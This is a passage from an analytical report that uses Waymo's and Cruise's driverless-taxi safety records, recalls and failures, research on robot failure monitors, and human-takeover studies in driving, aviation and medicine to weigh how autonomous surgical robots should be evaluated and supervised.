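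Better sensors might also widen the range of patients a robot can treat. Giesen explains that near-infrared light can't show deep veins, so without ultrasound Aletta would have had to exclude many patients with obesity. With ultrasound, its success rate among the obese patients it tried was 97.4%. Surgeons can already inject a dye that makes bile ducts glow under near-infrared light, which could help a robot find them before cutting. But the glow penetrates only several millimetres of tissue, so it is faintest in patients with thick fat or inflammation, and a robot would need it most in those patients.

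## Driverless taxis in daily service

Driverless taxis have a much longer record of unsupervised work than any surgical robot. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried the public in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Police records of crashes on similar streets provide a human benchmark. Companies must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Together, these records show how much harm the cars do on average and some of the situations they still get wrong.

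### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the cars' crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. It includes every crash of each kind, regardless of fault. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

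| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

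Luck could have affected the first row, because three crashes is a small number. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. On that model, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Neither range accounts for error in the human benchmark.

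To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers counted the vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate and divided by the miles people drove there. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crowded streets have more crashes. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers divided the injury-crash rate by 0.68. They made no such adjustment for serious injuries.

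The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and includes almost no driving in snow, which is rare in these cities. The results therefore apply to city streets in mostly mild weather.

### What outside researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Companies have to report minor crashes that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Of the 736 crashes left after they removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, 22% met this standard.

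Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same areas, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60 to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Whether anyone was injured is unknown for seven of the 64 Waymo crashes, but even if all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still have been about 72% lower than the human rate.

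The result depends on the team's judgement of which crashes warranted a police report. Teoh and colleagues were sure about only 25 of the 64 crashes and marked the other 39 as "maybe". Without those 39, Waymo's rate would be about 88% below the human rate, so 68% is a cautious estimate. However, the companies wrote the crash descriptions and sometimes left out details. The study is also a preprint that the team has submitted to a journal.

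Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. These results differ partly because the first covers injuries and the second mostly covers damage. But Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is also 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS benchmark of 1.27. Removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes lowers its benchmark only to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use.

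Waymo's choice seems fairer in principle, since its cars mostly drive in the dense part of the city, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. A comparison that is deliberately harsh on Waymo avoids that model. Waymo's own count is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's human rate across all its cities is 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though the human figure omits unreported crashes.

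Empty cars also complicate comparisons with human drivers, because a taxi driving to its next passenger has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint from November, compared crashes above a certain severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers, a gap of about 38 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, which narrows the gap to about 22 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the original gap.

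The 42% figure can't be applied directly to Waymo's safety advantage, because Jang studied how bad crashes are, not how often they happen, and the sample had only 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Trips with passengers may also take place on different roads and at different times from trips without them. As a rough estimate, if all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as the crashes with passengers in that sample, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 72%. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any airbag went off were also 82% fewer.

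Little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers comes from its cars being fairly new, though newer cars are safer than old ones. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

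There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have well under half the injury crash rate of average drivers on city streets. This evidence does not support the same conclusion about other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate.

### Average drivers and skilled ones

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues explain that it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could. A comparison with skilled practitioners would use sober, attentive drivers or professional taxi drivers. Waymo says that nobody publishes suitable data on taxi drivers or knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

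If skilled drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64% in a comparison with them. If they had a fifth as many, it would shrink to 10%. So Waymo's cars may well be safer than skilled drivers, but the published crash rates can't show by how much.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often, a difference that could have been due to chance. Similarly, Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. This is what one would expect of a very attentive driver who can't prevent other people's mistakes. However, a car that brakes abruptly could also cause crashes in which someone else hits it.

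### Deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers in this respect. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the reports for 2021 to 2024. At the human rate in their data, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

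The longer record of 271.3 million miles is more informative. At the same human rate, that distance would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, but its category of serious injury or worse includes them and contains about three crashes. Even if all three were fatal, that would be half the expected number. A driver no safer than average would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the difference could be luck. The human rate also comes from whole urban areas, which have faster roads than the ones Waymo mostly uses, so six may be too high.

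Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its rate of deaths with that of human drivers. It has simulated how its software would have behaved in fatal crashes that people had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they rely on Waymo's own reconstruction of each crash.

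### Does a low crash rate show that the cars can handle everything?

Waymo argues that its cars can handle the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. The cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. Waymo says the cars' crash rate would not be so low if they couldn't deal with many of these situations.

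The argument works for situations that are fairly common and likely to end in a crash when a driver gets them wrong. It works less well for mistakes that usually don't cause one. A car can pass a school bus illegally a hundred times without hitting a child, and none of those mistakes will appear in the crash statistics.

When the software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to remote staff, who provide information but don't steer the car. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows good industry practice. The crash record covers the cars and staff working together, so it doesn't show how the cars would do without help.

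### School buses

In every American state, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Learner drivers know this rule, and buses stop many times every school day. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

The school district in Austin then documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. NHTSA thought there had probably been other, unreported cases. Waymo said no one had been injured.

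The cars had usually detected the school bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus would sometimes set off again before its lights went off or its stop arm folded back. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. That rule was sensible in most traffic, but here it overrode the more important rule of waiting for the bus. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car could start moving again if the software calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

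The fault affected software from the release of 20 August 2025 onwards. Waymo finished updating the fleet by 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no figures for the cars or for human drivers.

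However, the violations continued. On 1 December, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute while students were boarding, as the school district's police chief told FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, began examining further cases. In one of them, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a car stopped for a bus and other vehicles drove past. The software then prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus.

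The update couldn't have prevented that worker's mistake. The other drivers also passed the bus, so people break this rule too, and Waymo's cars may indeed break it less often. But the car had been right to stop, and asking for help made the outcome worse.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another violation on 25 March 2026, when a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had stopped to load and unload students. The NTSB was also looking at reports that Waymo's cars had driven past lowered arms at railway crossings and that one had gone the wrong way on a university campus.

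On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that it did so because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the date of the fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

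Both statements could be true, and neither establishes whether the cars are now safe around buses. The faulty software had been on the road for about 89 days when Waymo finished the update, and the new inquiry began 354 days later. If the update had changed nothing, about 80% of incidents would have come after it because that period was longer. A majority of incidents after the update is therefore compatible with some improvement, but not with a fix that worked properly from the start. The lack of citations since March is a good sign, but schools were on holiday for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

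A better measure would be violations per stopped bus that the cars encounter. If the cars had met 10,000 stopped buses since March and passed none illegally, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be 3 in 10,000. Waymo could probably count these encounters from its own recordings.

### Whether to keep the cars running

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the fault. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop a fleet when it has proof that the software is breaking traffic laws. He also points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars.

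The best argument for keeping the cars in service is that people would otherwise have driven some of their miles. By Waymo's figures for Austin, its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.25, so replacing a million Waymo miles with human ones would cause almost three more injury crashes. But those figures average over all streets and hours. They don't show the risk to a child getting off a bus, who gets no benefit from fewer collisions at intersections across town. Safety drivers during school hours would have protected the children and kept the cars on the road, at some cost to Waymo.

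People also disagree about how to count the violations. Waymo's fleet covers as many miles as a large number of human drivers, so it seems unfair to treat 20 citations as one driver's record. But if 20 people each pass a bus once, most will probably be more careful afterwards, while the same software will repeat the mistake until somebody changes it.

### Floods, roadworks and a blackout

Waymo's cars also had trouble with flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. A car that enters deep water can lose control. As with the school buses, the sensors detected the hazard, but the software didn't respond well enough.

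The flooding recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), Waymo had tightened the limits on the weather its cars could drive in and updated their maps by 20 April, while it was still working on a permanent fix. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain (the conditions in which they are designed to drive), which probably made passengers safer but meant the cars could handle fewer situations than before. A human driver who reached a flooded road would usually just turn around.

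NHTSA reported a similar case in 2026, in which Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving across the fleet, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. This fault would hardly affect the crash comparison, which excludes freeways.

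A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put many traffic lights out of action at once. Drivers at a dead traffic light stop and take turns. Waymo's cars could do this too, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the street, blocking traffic.

A hypothetical example shows why this happens so suddenly. Twenty remote workers who each answer two questions a minute can together answer 40. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute and nobody waits long. If a blackout raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour there are 600 unanswered questions, and a new one waits 15 minutes. A company that judged its staffing by average demand would think it had four times as many people as it needed.

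Hundreds of driverless taxis that stop to ask for help can block fire engines, even though each car is usually behaving safely and would be only a minor nuisance on its own. A test with one car at one dead traffic light would not reveal this problem.

### When the response makes things worse

The most serious failure of this kind involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. Teoh and colleagues write that it dragged her and probably injured her further.

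Pulling over is a good response to most minor crashes because it clears the road, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was. Engineers had made pulling over the car's safe state after a crash, and the software did so without recognising that somebody was trapped. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month, and its programme later shut down. NHTSA found that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully.

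The Cruise car was not at fault for the first impact, and a human driver might not have avoided the second. But the right response afterward would have been obvious to people, though shock might have kept them from thinking clearly. A driver who knew that someone was under the car would almost certainly have stayed put.

It's less clear how a skilled driver would have done in another case. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. According to the NTSB, the car was going 17 miles an hour before it braked, and the child had minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the school and the young pedestrians nearby. A careful parent might have slowed down well before any child stepped out. Crash statistics don't separate skill at anticipating danger from skill at braking quickly.

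### One fault in every car

Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently. If one driver in Austin misunderstands the rule about school buses, drivers in Atlanta are unaffected. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a new fault in how they handled school buses appeared in both cities within weeks. Jang argues in a paper on insurance pricing that each software release changes the risk abruptly, whereas the risk from human drivers changes slowly. Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many releases, so they are weaker evidence about the next release than the total suggests.

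Shared software also has advantages. Waymo could limit where all its cars drove in the rain and change the software in each of them, while nobody could retrain every driver in Texas within a month. Because Waymo owns the fleet, it didn't have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage. It can also use what it learns from one crash in Phoenix to improve every car in Los Angeles.

A fix can reach every car and still fail, as the school bus fix did at first. A company also has to know that there is a fault. A television station and a school district's cameras recorded the school bus violations, and it isn't clear when Waymo would have noticed them otherwise.

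### What carries over to surgery

As with the taxis, a surgical robot's low average injury rate could hide situations it handles badly. Hospitals would therefore need to record mistakes that happened to cause no harm, such as a clip that the robot almost placed on the wrong duct.

Surgical robots are unlikely to build up a record as precise as Waymo's soon. If surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, a robot would have to do about 340,000 operations before the number of injuries expected at that rate matched the 1,024 crashes in Waymo's record.

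Comparing robots with surgeons is also different from comparing them with drivers. An attentive, sober person would also avoid many of the crashes that Waymo's cars avoid. Surgeons are highly trained, they concentrate on one patient, and a team watches them work. A robot whose only advantage was never being drunk or distracted would have a much smaller advantage over surgeons than over drivers. It could still have an advantage over surgeons who are tired or rarely do the operation.

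The difference between detecting a hazard and responding to it matters at least as much in surgery. Suppose a robot stops because it sees a third tube, then calculates that waiting prolongs the anaesthetic and goes ahead. A test that ended when the robot stopped would count this as a success, as would a test that ended when a Waymo car stopped for the bus. Testers should follow the robot until a surgeon has taken over or the danger has passed. They should also look for pairs of rules that can conflict, since the rule about blocking buses seemed harmless until it conflicted with the rule about stopping for them.

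The remote help that driverless taxis use would work badly for surgical robots. A taxi can wait at a dead traffic light while somebody looks at its cameras, but a patient with a bleeding artery needs a surgeon in the room. If several robots shared one surgeon, they could also have to wait for help, as the cars did in the blackout, for example if a faulty batch of clips caused trouble in three operating theatres on the same morning.

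Shared faults could be more dangerous in surgery because harm can take longer to appear. Suppose hospitals use robots for 1,000 gallbladder operations a week, and an update raises the rate of duct injuries from 0.2% to 1%, or from 2 a week to 10. If doctors need six weeks to notice the pattern, 48 extra patients will have been injured. If 200 surgeons each did five of those operations a week instead, one surgeon's recurring mistake would affect only about 30 patients over the same six weeks, and few of them would be injured.

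A fix might also take longer to reach surgical robots. Hospitals would probably own them and might delay an update until their staff had checked it. Regulators may also have to approve the change. The quickest protection would be to bar the robots from the risky part of the job until engineers understand the fault, as Waymo did for floods and freeways. That is possible only if each hospital still has enough surgeons with recent practice at doing the work by hand.

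## Studies of people taking over from machines

Many designs for autonomous robots give ordinary cases to the machine and difficult ones to a person. For this to work, the machine has to detect that it can't handle a case and alert the person early enough. The person has to be present, be paying attention, understand what is happening and still have the skill to finish the job. If each of these six conditions is met 95% of the time, independently of the others, the handover works only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

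### Declining cases

A robot can avoid some handovers by declining a case before it starts. Many learned systems can produce a confidence score for each case, and the developer sets a threshold below which a person does the work. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but reduces the share of cases the robot takes. The numbers below are invented and describe a robot offered 1,000 gallbladder operations.

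| Lowest confidence accepted | Operations accepted (coverage) | Failures among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 (100%) | 60 | 6.0% |
| 0.70 | 850 (85%) | 22 | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 600 (60%) | 6 | 1.0% |
| 0.97 | 300 (30%) | 2 | 0.7% |

As the threshold rises, the robot declines more operations for each additional failure it avoids. At first it declines about four, but when the threshold goes from 0.90 to 0.97 it declines 75.

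In the two failures in the last row, the robot was confident but wrong. A stray duct hidden under fat could cause such a failure, because the image would look like an ordinary case. Developers can check the robot's confidence scores by testing whether it succeeds in about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.90, but the results apply only to cases like those tested.

Declining cases in advance also can't help with problems that appear partway through an operation. The robot needs a monitor that runs during the task to detect those.

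### Detecting failures during a task

Researchers have built several such monitors for general-purpose robot policies. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one on the policy's internal activity, which differs when an attempt is failing. The monitor calculates a failure score throughout the task. The team recorded scores from successful attempts and set the alarm limit so that only a given share of those attempts, such as 10%, would ever cross it.

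This method limits the rate of false alarms if later attempts resemble the recorded ones, but it doesn't limit the rate of missed failures. In simulation, the two versions of the monitor scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one about 82% of the time on tasks they had trained on and about 78% on new tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. In examples from a physical robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. In surgery, a similar delay could mean that the alarm came after an artery had slipped from a clip.

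*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to give earlier warnings. It scores the current camera image, predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next few movements, and scores that prediction too. It raises the alarm if either score is too high. The table shows its results with four policies in simulation. The percentages are calculated from the paper's published averages.

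| Policy | Failures caught | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Average point at which it caught a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 17% of the way through |
| π0 | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| π0.5 | 86% | 29% | 20% |
| Fast-WAM | 66% | 11% | 39% |

Some of the early catches may be luck, since a monitor that often raises false alarms will sometimes raise one early in an attempt that later fails for another reason. Other methods in the comparison did well on one measure but poorly on others. Diff-DAgger caught 99% of π0's failures but also raised the alarm in 93% of the successful attempts. FIPER gave false alarms in only 7% of OpenVLA's successful attempts, but missed 31% of the failures and caught the rest, on average, almost three-quarters of the way through the attempt.

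Liu and colleagues report the monitor's balanced accuracy on a physical robot, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. It was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates, with 40 attempts at each. A score of 71% could mean that the monitor catches 90% of failures and interrupts 48% of successes, or that it catches 50% and interrupts 8%, so two robots with the same score could be very different to work with. On simulated tasks that the monitor hadn't been trained on, balanced accuracy fell from 77% to 68%.

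The specification for clipping and cutting allows the robot to miss 1 in 100 departures from its domain and to stop needlessly in 5 of 100 operations, a balanced accuracy of about 97%. With π0, the monitor meets the limit on false alarms but misses 22% of failures. In the earlier example, 5% of operations leave the domain and 20% of misses injure the duct. At those rates, the monitor's misses would add 22 injuries in 10,000 operations, while the specification allows 5 in total.

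A monitor built for one surgical task might do better than these general ones, but it would need examples of failure to train on. The cloth-folding monitor was trained on 200 recorded attempts by a robot that fails about 40% of the time, and nobody could collect data like that on patients.

Even a good monitor would raise many false alarms, because most operations go well. Suppose it catches 90% of problems and raises a false alarm in 10% of trouble-free operations. If 5% of operations have a problem, 1,000 operations would produce 45 real alarms and 95 false ones.

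*RAFAIL* (2026) attributes part of the problem to monitors that respond to anything unusual. Such monitors can raise an alarm over a harmless change in the scene but miss a subtle, serious error. The paper proposes tracking only the relationships between objects that matter for the task, which for clipping might include the position of the clip relative to the duct.

Another option is to combine monitors for different kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one for erratic movement and another for a robot that moves steadily but makes no progress on its task. According to the thesis, combining monitors can increase false alarms. Two monitors that each interrupt 5% of successful attempts could together interrupt up to 10%.

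### Bainbridge's argument

When the alarm does work, a person has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes that person's job harder. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can, which leaves operators to do the tasks that were too difficult to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

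Bainbridge argued that people are bad at both monitoring a machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. When the machine fails, something unusual is already going on, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had less practice. Understanding the situation also takes time. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, which someone responding to an alarm can't do.

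The most reliable machines may require the most operator training, because their operators get the fewest chances to take over. The first people to supervise an automated system learned to do the job by hand, so a trial in which today's surgeons successfully take over from a robot would not show that surgeons who trained alongside robots could do the same.

Bainbridge argues that designers shouldn't count on a person as a backup without checking that the person can do the job. This argument doesn't establish that automation does more harm than good, and airliners became much safer over the decades in which they became more automated. Researchers have tested parts of Bainbridge's claim in cars, aircraft and medicine.

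### Taking over a car

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, mostly in simulators, of how long people need to take over from an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. People were slower when they were holding a phone or when the situation was less urgent, and faster if they had already done a takeover.

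In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given 5 seconds acted sooner but made worse decisions, checking their mirrors less and braking more. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

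These experiments could overestimate or underestimate how well people take over from real machines. People in a simulator expect something to happen within the hour, whereas a surgeon might supervise a robot for months without an emergency. But nothing real is at stake in a simulator, so some people may not try as hard. Either way, a designer who allows a surgeon three seconds because drivers grab the wheel in about that time would be making a mistake, because grabbing the wheel is not the same as regaining control.

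### Monitoring in aviation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers do a simulated flying task while an automated system managed the engines. The volunteers caught only about a third of the automation's failures when it was consistently reliable, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They caught nearly all the failures when watching the automation was their only task. This is encouraging for a surgeon whose only task is to watch a robot, though the sessions were short and failures were far more frequent than they would be with a robot fit for patients.

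People may fail to take over safely even when they are alerted promptly and have several minutes to act. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The crew knew at once that they had to fly by hand. They put the aircraft into a stall, apparently never recognised it, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after taking over. All 228 people on board died.

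*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills pilots lose by putting 16 airline pilots in a simulator and taking away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but many had trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of where they were or recognising that an instrument had failed. If surgeons are similar, they may keep their dexterity but get worse at reading the anatomy, which matters more for avoiding bile duct injuries.

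### Surgeons as supervisors

Researchers have done very little of this work with surgeons. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a surgical handover, but reports that developers of surgical automation rarely assess handovers. Cho and colleagues also found that surgeons' oversight of autonomous systems had received far less attention than the systems themselves.

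In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers used the control console of a da Vinci surgical robot to drive a simulated car. They took over in emergencies, after both true and false alarms. The researchers measured how well the drivers understood the scene, partly by freezing the simulation and asking them questions about it. The same method would suit surgeons who supervise a robot, but results from drivers avoiding traffic don't show how quickly a surgeon would find a bleeding artery.

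In the live-animal trials, the surgeon was too involved to count as a supervisor. With the rabbits, for example, the surgeon signalled each phase of an operation that lasted about half a minute, which is very different from taking over after 20 minutes of watching.

Studies of surgeon-controlled robots suggest that even surgeons who are actively operating can lose track of what is happening around them. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons at a console tend to become immersed in the image and block out the rest of the room, and the staff beside the patient can disengage because they have less to do. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* reports that nurses considered thinking ahead more important than in other surgery, partly because an assistant has to remove one instrument from the robot's arm before fitting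 another. In an emergency, the delay would therefore include the time staff need to respond and change instruments, as well as the surgeon's reaction time.

### Loss of skill

The most direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

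Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors began using AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Rogelberg (2025).

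But the study was observational, and it compared different patients before and after. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

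Two details strengthen the doubts. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. And with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. These systems normally increase detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered the rates in that period, though this drop could also be chance.

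A review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in the Polish study. Two prospective studies found none:

- Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after were about the same.
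- *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at one Japanese centre over three years. Detection without AI didn't decline.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase. The Polish estimate, a 31% reduction, is outside that range, though the two studies used different AI systems and counted different growths. A large loss of skill from this kind of AI looks unlikely.

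An autonomous surgical robot could damage skills more than AI does in colonoscopy. Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy still steer the endoscope and search the bowel themselves, so they keep practising. A robot that took over easy gallbladder removals would take whole operations away from surgeons, including the ones trainees learn on.

### A bleed during an autonomous step

In the earlier example, a clip slips off the cut cystic artery, which then loses 50 ml of blood a minute. If 10 ml is enough to hide the artery and the nearby ducts, the surgeon can see them clearly for only 12 seconds. The times below for three arrangements are assumptions.

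| Step | Surgeon watching with free hands | Surgeon already holding an instrument | Robot grips the artery itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot detects the blood | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Surgeon works out what is bleeding | 7 s | 3 s | – |
| Surgeon takes the controls | 4 s | – | – |
| Instrument reaches and grips the artery | 5 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| **Total** | **18 s** | **9 s** | **4 s** |
| Blood lost | 15 ml | About 8 ml | About 3 ml |

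The surgeon with free hands arrives six seconds after blood has blocked the view, and has to suck it away before they can safely grip anything. The surgeon already holding an instrument has three seconds to spare. If the artery bled twice as fast, the view would last only six seconds and this surgeon would also be too late. A surgeon who had to walk in from the next room would take a minute or more.

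Only the robot that grips the artery can cope with the faster bleed. It would also give the surgeon time to take over calmly. But under the safe-state requirement, it needs a grasper beside the artery before the cut, because a robot that reached through blood could crush the bile duct. It also has to detect the bleed. If its monitor missed one bleed in five, the surgeon would have to notice those bleeds unaided.

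### Ways to make handovers safer

In driving simulators, people respond faster if they have already practiced taking over once. Surgical teams already rehearse emergencies with robots that a surgeon steers, and could do the same with autonomous ones. As Bainbridge pointed out about simulators in general, a rehearsal can only include failures that somebody has thought of. Teams should also rehearse without knowing when the alarm will come or whether it will be real.

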